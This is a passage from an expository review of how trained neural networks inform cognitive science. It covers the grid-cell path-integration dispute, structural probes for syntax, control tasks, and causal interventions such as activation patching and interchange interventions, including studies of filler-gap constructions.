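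A dispute about rats' sense of position is the best-documented case of design choices producing a result that researchers credited to the task. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that supplies input to the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places, and on a map of the floor these places form a regular hexagonal lattice. Neuroscientists connect the cells with path integration, in which an animal keeps track of where it is by adding up its own movements:

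new position = old position + velocity × time

In 2018, two groups trained recurrent networks to do this sum. The hidden units in a recurrent network feed back into one another, which carries information forward in time. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, reported grid-like patterns in the hidden units. Andrea Banino and colleagues, in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, wrote that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If so, training on the task alone produced the brain's solution, which would be a good reason to think the brain uses grid cells because of that task.

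In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) accepted the general idea but criticised both results. Cueva and Wei's lattices were square. Banino's units scored no higher for hexagonal regularity than smoothed random noise, and the network lost track of position outside the arena it had trained in. Sorscher and colleagues obtained clean hexagons by preventing the hidden units' activity from going below zero and using a particular kind of target for the output.

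Each output unit stands for one location, roughly like the hippocampus's place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular place. Training teaches the unit to respond according to the animal's distance d from that location:

target(d) = A·exp(−d²/2σ²) − B·exp(−d²/2τ²), with τ larger than σ

If B is zero, the target is a Gaussian bump. Otherwise, the target is that bump minus a wider one, and with suitable heights the unit is active near its location and suppressed in a ring around it. Any such shape is a sum of waves, and the strongest waves in a Gaussian bump are the longest ones. Subtracting the wider bump can cancel them. A bump twice as wide, for example, cancels the very longest waves when it is a quarter as high. Waves of one intermediate length then dominate the targets, and hidden units that have to reproduce the targets efficiently come to carry waves of that length. Three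 of these waves crossing at 60 degrees make a hexagonal lattice. According to Sorscher and colleagues' theory, forbidding negative activity favours this combination.

The theory explains the hexagons well, but it is mostly about the targets, and path integration plays little part in it. Sorscher and colleagues themselves got hexagons from a simple feedforward network that did no path integration.

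Schaeffer and colleagues had made this the main point of their 2022 critique. They trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, activation function, learning procedure, output targets and random starting point. They counted a network as successful if its position error was under 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one hidden unit scored above 0.8 for hexagonal regularity. Most networks learned the task, but few passed the lenient test for grid cells, even though the search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced them before.

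Whether grids formed depended mostly on the output target. Networks trained to output position as coordinates, or as plain bumps, tracked it well without forming grids. Grids appeared with a target called a difference of softmaxes, which is closely related to the formula above. The earlier papers printed that formula with two bumps of equal height, but their code used the softmax version. Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the printed formula, and no grids formed. They also searched the range of heights where grids were possible in theory. Of 1,086 runs, one did as well as runs with the softmax target, but two others with the same settings and different random starting points did poorly.

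Even when grids formed, they lacked some properties of real ones. A rodent has several groups of grid cells, called modules, each with its own spacing. The networks almost always formed a single module, and its spacing depended on the target width the programmer chose. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more like real place cells, which respond over areas of different sizes and often in several places, the networks tracked position just as accurately but no longer formed grids.

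According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher's group took the critique as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and replied that the theory had already covered the critique's findings. The group also argued that grids survive changes in the width of the target and that, with the right settings, plain bumps can produce lattices. It released new code for those settings.

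Schaeffer and colleagues answered that every network needs some tuning, and that they had objected only to choices that had nothing to do with path integration, were made to get grids, and were then left out of the headline claim. They added that the reply's tests covered only target widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, and that between 8 and 20 centimetres grids appeared at some widths but not at others. The new code used a more elaborate network and produced square lattices. These disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced dropout, a procedure that randomly switches off units during training, though the network still tracked position.

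The critics were right to reject the original claim that training a generic network to path-integrate is enough to produce grid cells. The sensitivity to settings is a weaker objection to Sorscher and colleagues' theory. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, point out that the brain could use the settings that work. They think it more damaging that nobody has observed place cells with the suppressed ring that the theory needs.

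Their review also describes a fair amount of agreement. Grid cells, on this account, are an accurate code for position that supports path integration under biological limits, such as low firing rates that can't go below zero. Training a network only to encode position can produce hexagonal lattices, but the lattices of different units are rotated relative to one another. Adding path integration to the objective aligns them, as in a real module. This makes sense because, if all the lattices in a module are shifted copies of one another, the active cell and the animal's step are enough to determine which cell should fire next. To get several modules, the objective must also reward a code in which each position has its own combination of active cells. Schaeffer's group has since trained networks that meet these conditions and form several modules.

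How the networks track position is still unclear. In rodents, cells that respond to both the lattice and the animal's heading appear to update the position. In standard recurrent networks, units with striped activity maps seem to do the updating, and the network can track position without its grid cells. Some of the more successful networks are designed so that each movement changes the connection weights directly, which avoids the question. Dorrell and Whittington note that such a network can never develop the heading-sensitive grid cells, so their absence is evidence only about the architecture.

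### Separating what training found from what the designer put in

Comparisons between networks settled much of this dispute, and most of them would work for any construct. The easiest is to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture and its initial random weights. Anything found there comes from the architecture, the stimuli or the method of analysis, not from training. The smoothed noise in the grid-cell dispute similarly showed how high a hexagon score could be without any learning, and Banino's units failed that comparison.

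Beating an untrained network shows that training mattered, but not which part of it. To find that out, the researcher changes the objective one piece at a time. For grid cells, the results look like this:

| What training required | Position tracking | Hexagonal patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Path integration, with coordinates or plain bumps as output | Good | No |
| Path integration, with a well-chosen surrounded bump as output | Good | Often, but not reliably |
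| Path integration, with surrounded bumps as varied as real place cells | Good | No |
| Encoding position with surrounded bumps, without path integration | Not required | Yes, but with lattices rotated relative to one another |

The first two rows differ only in the form of the output, so path integration alone can't explain the hexagons. Comparing the second row with the last shows that path integration does explain the alignment. A researcher who had trained only the second kind of network couldn't have drawn either conclusion.

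Researchers should also train each version several times with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Three successes in three runs are weak evidence that a pattern is reliable, because a pattern that appears in only 37% of runs will produce that result about one time in twenty. A pattern that appears in 74% of runs will produce ten successes in ten runs about as often. Networks that all succeed may still have learned different algorithms for the task, so researchers have to look inside more than one of them.

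*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) is a good example of reporting how a result depends on the random seed and model settings. Every seed produced units with grid-like firing. The researchers then varied three settings over a thousand combinations and reported where the grids failed as well as where they formed. Hiding a larger share of the input, for instance, removed the grid pattern but not the place cells.

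The training data need the same treatment. Misra and Mahowald, whose work Carvalho and Lampinen describe, removed certain difficult constructions from a language model's training text, so the model can't have memorised them. It could still handle them, apparently by composing pieces of simpler constructions, but only if the simpler ones had appeared with enough variety in their wording.

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition, applies this idea to the quantity of data, since language models usually learn from far more text than any child hears. The standard limit for entrants' training text is 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. Carvalho and Lampinen report that models trained on human-like quantities of text can learn complex syntactic features that linguists had taken as evidence of innate structure. This finding weakens the argument that children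 couldn't learn these features from what they hear.

A language model's success in learning a construction from text doesn't establish that children learn it the same way. Shah and colleagues point out that a child learns by interacting with other people, while a language model learns by predicting words in a fixed body of text. A model whose progress resembles a child's may therefore be improving for different reasons. They recommend changing the data, their order or the architecture and checking whether the course of learning changes as the theory predicts. Such checks are even more necessary when a model fails. If a data-limited model never masters a construction, the text may contain too little information, or that particular network may be bad at using it. Only training a different network on the same text can help to tell which.

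## Finding what the network represents

A network that passes these comparisons is still only a large collection of numbers. When a language model processes a sentence, for example, each layer produces a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, called activations, for every word. Researchers call this list the word's vector. To find out what information about the sentence the activations carry, the researcher has to decide which ones to read together.

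### Units, directions, features and geometry

Berkeley and colleagues read their logic network one hidden unit at a time, which works if each unit has a job of its own. But information can also be spread over several units. Suppose two units have these activations for four kinds of noun:

| Noun | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular animal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Plural animal | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
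| Singular tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural tool | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The sum of the two units' activations separates animals from tools, and their difference separates singulars from plurals, but neither unit alone makes either distinction. Researchers call such a weighted combination a direction because it defines a direction in the space whose axes are the units.

A network may also use more directions to represent features than it has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, these directions are nearly perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another only slightly. To recover them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each list of activations from a much longer list of candidate features, only a few of which can be active at once.

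Researchers can also study the geometry of a whole layer, meaning which stimuli produce similar patterns across all its units. In an early example from 1991, Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most, to follow the hidden state of a small recurrent network from word to word through a sentence (mentioned in Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

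Each choice is a guess about how the network organises information, and a wrong guess can hide a construct that the network represents. Someone who inspected only single units in the table above might report that the network has no representation of plurals. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore recommend treating the unit of description as a hypothesis. They observe that researchers tend to assume a phenomenon is organised at whichever level gave promising results. Researchers studying the prefrontal cortex could still decode task details from a population of neurons after leaving out the individually selective ones. Yet Bau and colleagues found single units in artificial networks that had recognisable meanings, and changing those units changed the networks' behaviour.

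Sparse features also don't divide up the activity in a unique way. Hu and colleagues report that separately trained autoencoders can yield different individual features even when the larger groups of directions are the same. A theorist who wants to match one feature to one psychological construct should at least check that the feature appears in a second run.

### How readable are single neurons?

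Many interpretability researchers gave up on interpreting single neurons because so many neurons seemed to have several unrelated jobs. The most famous example, in a vision network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that, in one language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

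Cammarata accepts that these percentages depend on where one stops counting weak activations and on what counts as one job. One neuron started out detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this generalisation rather than arbitrary mixing. That is a reasonable description of the network, but a person still has to judge what belongs together as "one job", and that job need not match a category in any psychological theory.

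The answer also depends on whether one looks at what makes a neuron fire or at what it contributes to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both. One neuron is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

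Readable neurons do not by themselves make a psychological theory, because each is only a small part of any explanation. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of one model's expert-neuron activations at each step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 models. The larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In one family, the number rose from about 14,000 for each token (a word or part of a word) in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

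Researchers can also read the residual stream, the running vector for each word that the layers read from and add to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition there rather than in MLP neurons. If Linsefors is right, the new results about neurons don't show how to read these word vectors, which most work on syntax uses. A single neuron is unlikely to represent a syntactic tree anyway, because the tree relates all the words of a sentence to one another.

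### The structural probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, without changing the network. A simple probe might take a word's vector and predict whether the word is a noun or a verb. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a probe that tests for a whole syntactic tree.

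They used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "the chef ran", "the" depends on "chef" and "chef" depends on "ran". The distance between any two words is the number of links between them, so "the" and "chef" are 1 apart, "chef" and "ran" are also 1 apart, and "the" and "ran" are 2 apart. These distances determine the whole shape of the tree, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

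The probe is a matrix B, a table of numbers that turns each word's vector h into a new vector Bh. Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that some B exists for which

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

Suppose B turns the vectors for "the", "chef" and "ran" into (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distances between them then equal the tree distances: 1² + 0² = 1 from "the" to "chef", 0² + 1² = 1 from "chef" to "ran", and 1² + 1² = 2 from "the" to "ran".

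Squaring the distances makes this possible for trees of any shape. If each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Unsquared distances fail when a word has three or more dependents. Each dependent would have to be 1 away from the word and 2 away from the other dependents, so every pair would have to sit on opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for three points.

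To find B, Hewitt and Manning took sentences for which people had already drawn the trees and minimised the average mismatch:

minimise over B: Σ (1/n²) Σ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here d(i, j) is the tree distance and n is the number of words in the sentence. The inner sum runs over pairs of words and the outer sum over sentences. The same B must work for every sentence, which makes the hypothesis demanding. On new sentences, they used B to compute the distance between every pair of words and drew the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. They then counted how many links matched the human tree. They also trained a second matrix B separately to make the squared length of Bh equal a word's depth below the top of the tree, which is 0 for "ran", 1 for "chef" and 2 for "the".

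They tried this on ELMo and BERT, two early language models trained on English text without any trees. The results on newspaper sentences were:

| What the tree came from | Correct links | Top word correct |
|---|---|---|
| A chain joining each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors before it uses any context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
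| The same vectors, passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first layer after training | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The chain does fairly well because almost half the links in these sentences join neighbouring words. Training added about 17 percentage points over the untrained layer, which has ELMo's architecture with random weights. The tree also takes up little of the available space. Hewitt and Manning gained no accuracy from giving Bh more than 64 or 128 numbers, although the original vectors in ELMo and BERT-large have 1,024.

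McGrath and Russin suggest that language models may owe their success to compositional syntax. They base this partly on work that Manning and colleagues published in 2020, which reconstructed syntactic trees from a model's internal states. The finding counts against eliminating syntactic trees from the theory of language. It is less useful for revising that theory, because Hewitt and Manning trained the probe that reconstructs the trees to match linguists' trees, and scored it on how well it did so. If a network grouped words in some better way, the difference would be scored as an error.

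A researcher can partly avoid this problem by using the probe on a question that its training trees were not drawn to answer. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tests an account from Chomsky's Minimalist programme. It trains the probe on ordinary dependency trees, then compares the probe's distances for chosen pairs of words across constructions, such as bare and infinitival ones. The evidence is then a difference between constructions rather than agreement with the annotators.

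### What later tests of the probe found

Researchers now know much more about what the structural probe misses, but they still use it. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), for example, fits a structural probe at each stage of a language model's processing and scores each kind of grammatical relation separately.

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the distance between two words cannot also represent the type and direction of their relation. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have trees of the same shape, with each name one link from the verb, so a perfect score on both sentences would not show that the network represents who loves whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn used this same contrast to introduce systematicity. The polar probe, a later version, also uses the angle between words to represent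 the type of relation.

The choice of probe also affects the score. When *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with an equally simple parser, the parser did better in seven of nine languages. A low score may therefore reflect the probe's design rather than the network's knowledge of syntax.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, then tested which links the probes get wrong. They built 80,000 sentences that varied one property at a time. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates the subject from its verb without making the structure deeper. Separating them by three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. The probes also did badly on deeply nested structures. At a depth of ten in ordinary text, they were about as accurate as the raw distances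 between word vectors, with no trained matrix. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the noun beside the verb tended to cause errors. Over ordinary text as a whole, the probes still recovered links far more accurately than the baselines.

An earlier article by Hewitt, the Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gave four example sentences in which the probe kept subject and verb close together despite the nouns between them. The larger test suggests that those were favourable cases. But the same article notes that language models assign higher probability to the verb form that agrees with the subject even when other nouns intervene, so the models do track the subject somehow. They might do so without using this tree, which would matter for theories of agreement. Or they might represent the tree in a form the probe can't extract, which would be a limitation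 of the probe. The probe may also have learned to favour links between neighbouring words from its training sentences, where such links are very common.

Another worry is that the probe relies on meaning. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested probes on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which keep English grammar but use invented words. According to Diego-Simón and colleagues, the probes' performance did not generalise to these sentences. If so, the probes' usual scores depend partly on which words tend to occur together. Diego-Simón and colleagues themselves found that a word's predictability in context made little difference, which seems to suggest otherwise. Both results could be right, because a model has learned which words usually occur with a familiar word, even when that word is unexpected, but can't have learned this for an invented word.

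### Control tasks

A probe is also a trained model, so a high score may mean only that the probe learned the task. A large probe can memorise that "chef" is a noun as long as the network's vector for "chef" differs from its vectors for other words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. In a control task, the researcher gives each word a random label, so that "chef" might always belong to category 7 and "ran" to category 2, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network can't represent these invented categories, so any success at predicting them comes from the probe. A good probe is selective, meaning it does well on the real task and badly on the control task.

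Suppose a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a simpler probe scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe's result is better evidence that the network represents parts of speech, even though its score on them is slightly lower, because the gap between its two scores is 26 points rather than 5.

Hewitt and Manning's probe is only a matrix, and it failed on ELMo's context-free vectors, so it can't work out a tree from the identities of the words. But a control task cannot detect every kind of misleading success. A probe that simply linked neighbouring words would get nearly half of the links right and could not learn the random links in a control task, so it would look selective. Yet it would be reading word order, which the network does represent, rather than syntax. To rule this out, the researcher needs a baseline such as the chain, which links each word to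 the next.

### A formula for the whole representation

Each probe tests for one property at a time. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose a formula for the entire representation, based on the tensor product, the multiplication that joined "John" to the role of lover in the earlier example:

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Each f is the vector for a filler, such as a word or a number, and each r is the vector for its role, such as "subject" or "second place". The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product. Zhang and McCoy also allow one fixed linear transformation of the result, since the network's axes need not match the formula's.

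They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers and fitted the formula to the hidden states. When they replaced a network's hidden state with the one given by the formula, the network still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. They also tested the formula's prediction that changing the second number from 1 to 5 shifts the hidden state by the same amount whatever the other numbers are. If so, subtracting the state for 3 1 0 from the state for 2 1 7 and adding the state for 3 5 0 should give a result close to the state for 2 5 7. Calculations of this kind identified the right sequence 99.2% of the time.

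The formula also explains why linear probes work, because reading off the number in second place uses the same arithmetic as separating a filler from its role. For a theorist interested in compositionality, a formula that fits is more useful than a high probe score because it specifies the parts and how they combine.

The evidence from real language is more limited. All the sentences followed one template, "the … will … the …", and Zhang and McCoy specified the roles of subject, verb and object themselves. For general language models, the formula explained a little over 60% of the variation in the vectors at the end of the sentence, compared with about 94% in the small networks. However, variation explained is a doubtful measure of how much of the network's solution a researcher understands.

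### Strong signals and important ones

In 2024, Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann trained networks to report several features of each input, on tasks where every feature mattered equally to the output. The networks learned all the features equally well, but simple features and those learned early took up more of the hidden activity than complex features or those learned late.

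For example, suppose a network sees two shapes, both red or both blue, and has to report their colour and whether the shapes are the same. One hidden unit has an activation of 3 for red and −3 for blue. Another has an activation of 1 for "same" and −1 for "different". Later layers can read both units perfectly by giving the second a larger weight. But if all the combinations are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so colour accounts for 90% of the variation and principal component analysis would put it first. The squared distance is 6² = 36 between two displays that differ only in colour and 2² = 4 between two that differ only in sameness, so a map of the layer's geometry would separate the displays mainly by colour.

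Half of the output the network must produce depends on the relation, but a psychologist with that map might conclude that the network does the task almost entirely by colour, and count this against theories in which people represent abstract relations. Comparisons between systems can go wrong for the same reason. Two networks, or a network and a brain, may look alike mainly because both have strong signals for the simple features, even if they handle the complex ones quite differently.

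Syntax may be affected too. A deeply nested link is presumably harder to compute than a link between neighbouring words, so when the structural probe fails on nested sentences, its score doesn't show whether the network lacks those links or represents them only weakly.

Training a separate probe for each feature helps, because the probe can amplify a weak signal. In the example, a probe would recover sameness as accurately as colour, but only if a researcher thought to test for it. Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders might reveal features that no theorist has thought of, but both are judged by how well they reproduce the overall activity, so they are the methods most likely to miss a weakly represented feature.

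A feature can also be easy to decode but have no effect on behaviour. Hu and colleagues describe a case in human vision where researchers could decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. They cite similar findings that artificial networks can encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require. A probe's accuracy also doesn't necessarily reflect how much a model's behaviour depends on the property being decoded.

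The network with two hidden units shows how this can happen. If a researcher set every weight leading out of the sameness unit to zero, a probe could still read sameness from that unit perfectly, but the network's output could no longer indicate it. To discover this, the researcher would have to change the unit's activity and see whether the output changed.

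## Testing whether the network uses what was found

In a causal intervention, researchers change a network's activity, weights or training to see how its output responds.

### Ablation

Ablation removes part of a network, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the network then fails at the task, that part probably contributes to it somehow.

Ablation can make a part look less important than it is. Hu and colleagues report that when researchers remove an attention head (a component that passes information between the words of a text) from a language model, later components partly make up for the loss. Something similar happens in mice. Before a planned movement, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not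 recover in time.

Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden loss also disturbs other circuits. A network may fail for a similar reason if its later layers never received a zero from that part during training.

Even an accurate measure of a part's importance doesn't show what the part does. If a network that adds three numbers fails without a certain unit, that unit might hold the first number, the sum of the first two, or the total.

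### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activity instead of removing it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on that sentence and saves the activity of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but with the saved activity in place of the component's own. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

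This is better evidence than a failure after ablation, because general damage could cause many wrong answers but is unlikely to cause that particular one. It still doesn't settle what the component holds, since the landmark's name, country or city would each lead to "Paris". Hu and colleagues add that the results can depend on how the researcher alters the input and measures the change in output.

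*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" as two names for the same operation. Researchers usually use "interchange intervention" when they follow a stricter procedure, in which they first write down an algorithm and work out what each swap should do if the network uses it.

### Interchange interventions

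Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers. A researcher gives it 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activity at one site with the activity from the same site when the network was adding 4, 5 and 7. The output depends on what the site holds:

| What the site holds | Sum after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |
| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 | 9 |
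| The second number | 1 + 5 + 3 | 9 |
| The sum of the first two | (4 + 5) + 3 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two | 1 + (5 + 7) | 13 |
| The sum of the first and third | (4 + 7) + 2 | 13 |
| The total | 4 + 5 + 7 | 16 |

An output of 12 supports an algorithm that adds the first two numbers and then the third. An output of 13 supports one that starts with the last two, though it also fits one that starts with the first and third. Without a swap, all these algorithms give 6, so a researcher who checked only the network's ordinary answers could not tell them apart.

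Different algorithms sometimes predict the same output, so the researcher makes many swaps and calculates the interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts. Suppose the inputs are random numbers from 0 to 9, and the site holds the sum of the first two. The algorithm that starts by adding the first two numbers will score 100%, while the one that starts by adding the last two will score about 7%, because the two algorithms' predictions match by coincidence about that often. If the network didn't use the site at all, both would score about 7%.

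A score between chance and 100% can show how to revise the algorithm. Suppose the first algorithm scores 55% on 100 swaps, and in all 45 failures the two new numbers add up to 10 or more. The site may then hold the sum only when it is a single digit, in which case the network must handle larger sums some other way. The chance score depends on the task. If the only answers are yes and no, an algorithm unrelated to the network can score about 50%.

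An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its steps corresponds to some part of the network and it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on those parts. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out this theory, interpretability researchers need to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's internal workings. Requiring a description to predict the effects of interventions at least makes it possible to show that the description is wrong.

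### Learning where to swap

The information a researcher wants to swap may lie along a direction that involves many units. Distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and others introduced, learns this direction from data. In its simplest form, the swap is

new activity = b + ((s − b) · a) a

where b is the activity for the base input, which the network is processing, and s is the activity for the source input, which supplies the replacement. The direction a has length 1. The part in the outer brackets is the difference between the two inputs along a. The formula moves b by that amount along a and leaves everything else as it was.

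In the earlier table of nouns, the difference between two units' activations separated singulars from plurals. Suppose the base is a singular animal, (1, 1), and the source is a plural tool, (1, −1). Swapping along the difference direction turns the base into (2, 0), the table's entry for a plural animal, so the swap changes the noun's number but not its category.

To find the direction a, the researcher freezes the network's weights, starts from an arbitrary direction, and uses backpropagation to adjust it until swaps along it produce the answers the algorithm predicts. The researcher then scores the direction on new pairs of inputs. If one direction isn't enough, the method rotates all the axes of the layer and swaps several coordinates at once.

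An early application involved a task that David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the relation within each pair is the same. Two circles and two stars count as a match, and so do two pairs of unlike objects. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task, but pigeons and other primates have not. Some researchers argued that it requires a symbolic architecture, with an algorithm that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results.

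Geiger and colleagues report that ordinary neural networks can learn the task and generalise it, and that the three-step algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network that did so. They couldn't match the algorithm's steps to groups of individual units, but could after rotating the axes. Nobody had programmed the steps into the network, but it is still close to a mere implementation because psychologists had already proposed the algorithm.

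### One mechanism for many constructions?

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but doesn't appear after it. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions have fillers and gaps, and linguists largely agree that these constructions share many properties. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether language models process these constructions with a shared mechanism.

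Boguraev and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether there is a filler. "I know who the man liked" can end there, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object, such as "him". Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in the model's activity that affects this difference. When they swapped activity along that direction from the first sentence into the second, the model predicted that the second would end without an object. They then used the same direction in other constructions, for instance to swap activity from "It was the boy that the man liked" into "It was clear that the man liked". If a direction learned from questions has the same effect here, the two constructions have something in common inside the model.

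The study covered seven constructions: two kinds of embedded question, ordinary questions, relative clauses, clefts (as in "It was the boy that the man liked"), pseudo-clefts and topicalization (as in "Actually, the boy the man liked"). It also had two controls. The first was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but shouldn't need this mechanism. The second changed the verb to create the same contrast in endings without a filler, since "ran" can end a sentence but "liked" needs an object.

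The main results come from Pythia, an open language model, in a version with 1.4 billion weights. Versions with 2.8 and 6.9 billion gave similar results. Instead of interchange intervention accuracy, Boguraev and colleagues measured how far a swap moved the model's expectations:

score = ln(P(him) / P(full stop)) before the swap + ln(P(full stop) / P(him)) after it

If "him" is nine times as likely as a full stop before the swap and a ninth as likely afterwards, the score is 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.4.

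They trained directions on all the constructions but one, then tested them on the one left out. In sentences with a single clause, the scores were significantly higher than for either control at every word position. Whether the filler was animate ("who") or inanimate ("what") also mattered. The regression they fitted to the scores implies these averages:

| Test sentences | Swap at the filler | Swap at the verb |
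|---|---|---|
| Construction in training, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Construction left out, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Construction in training, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Construction left out, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

Changing the construction barely affected swaps at the verb, which is good evidence for a shared mechanism. Changing the animacy reduced the score much more, even within one construction. The usual accounts of English filler–gap sentences give animacy no important role, so this could be an informative implementation. Boguraev and colleagues compare it to the "lexical boost" in people, who reuse a sentence structure more readily when some of its words are repeated. But part of the effect may arise because changing the animacy usually also changes the expected pronoun from "him" to "it", and a direction trained to suppress "him" may not suppress "it".

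In a further experiment, Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on one construction at a time. Directions from common constructions tended, weakly, to work well on others, and directions from other constructions tended to work well on rare ones. The researchers suggest that rare constructions appear too seldom in the training data for the model to develop separate mechanisms for them, so it processes them with the mechanisms for common, similar ones. Relative clauses and topicalization were exceptions. Relative clauses were the most common construction, with 504 examples in a collection of 16,622 sentences, but their directions didn't transfer widely. Topicalization had only six examples, but other constructions' directions didn't work well on it. The researchers attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences from the other constructions. This is plausible, but they proposed it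 after seeing the results, and with so few constructions, the effects of frequency and similarity are hard to separate.

Directions learned from sentences with one clause also transferred only weakly to sentences with two, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked as far as "nurse", where the two kinds of sentence are still alike, lost their effect at "said", and partly regained it by "liked". A fully modular account of syntax predicts better transfer.

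*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) repeated part of the study on a smaller model trained on the BabyLM challenge's 100 million words. Directions scored 10.56 within questions and 9.79 within topicalization. They scored 7.82 when transferred from topicalization to questions, and 6.21 when transferred from questions to topicalization. The smaller model therefore also had a partly shared mechanism. Transfer was stronger from topicalization, the rarer construction, to questions, which was the opposite of what Desai and Nair had predicted.

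Scores exceeded 8 only after about 50 million tokens of training. At 10 million tokens, which corresponds to ages 2 to 5, scores were about 3, yet children are sensitive to these dependencies at around 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that learners need biases specific to language. Their results count against this model as an account of how children learn, but Desai and Nair tested only one architecture, and another general-purpose one might learn faster.

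### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

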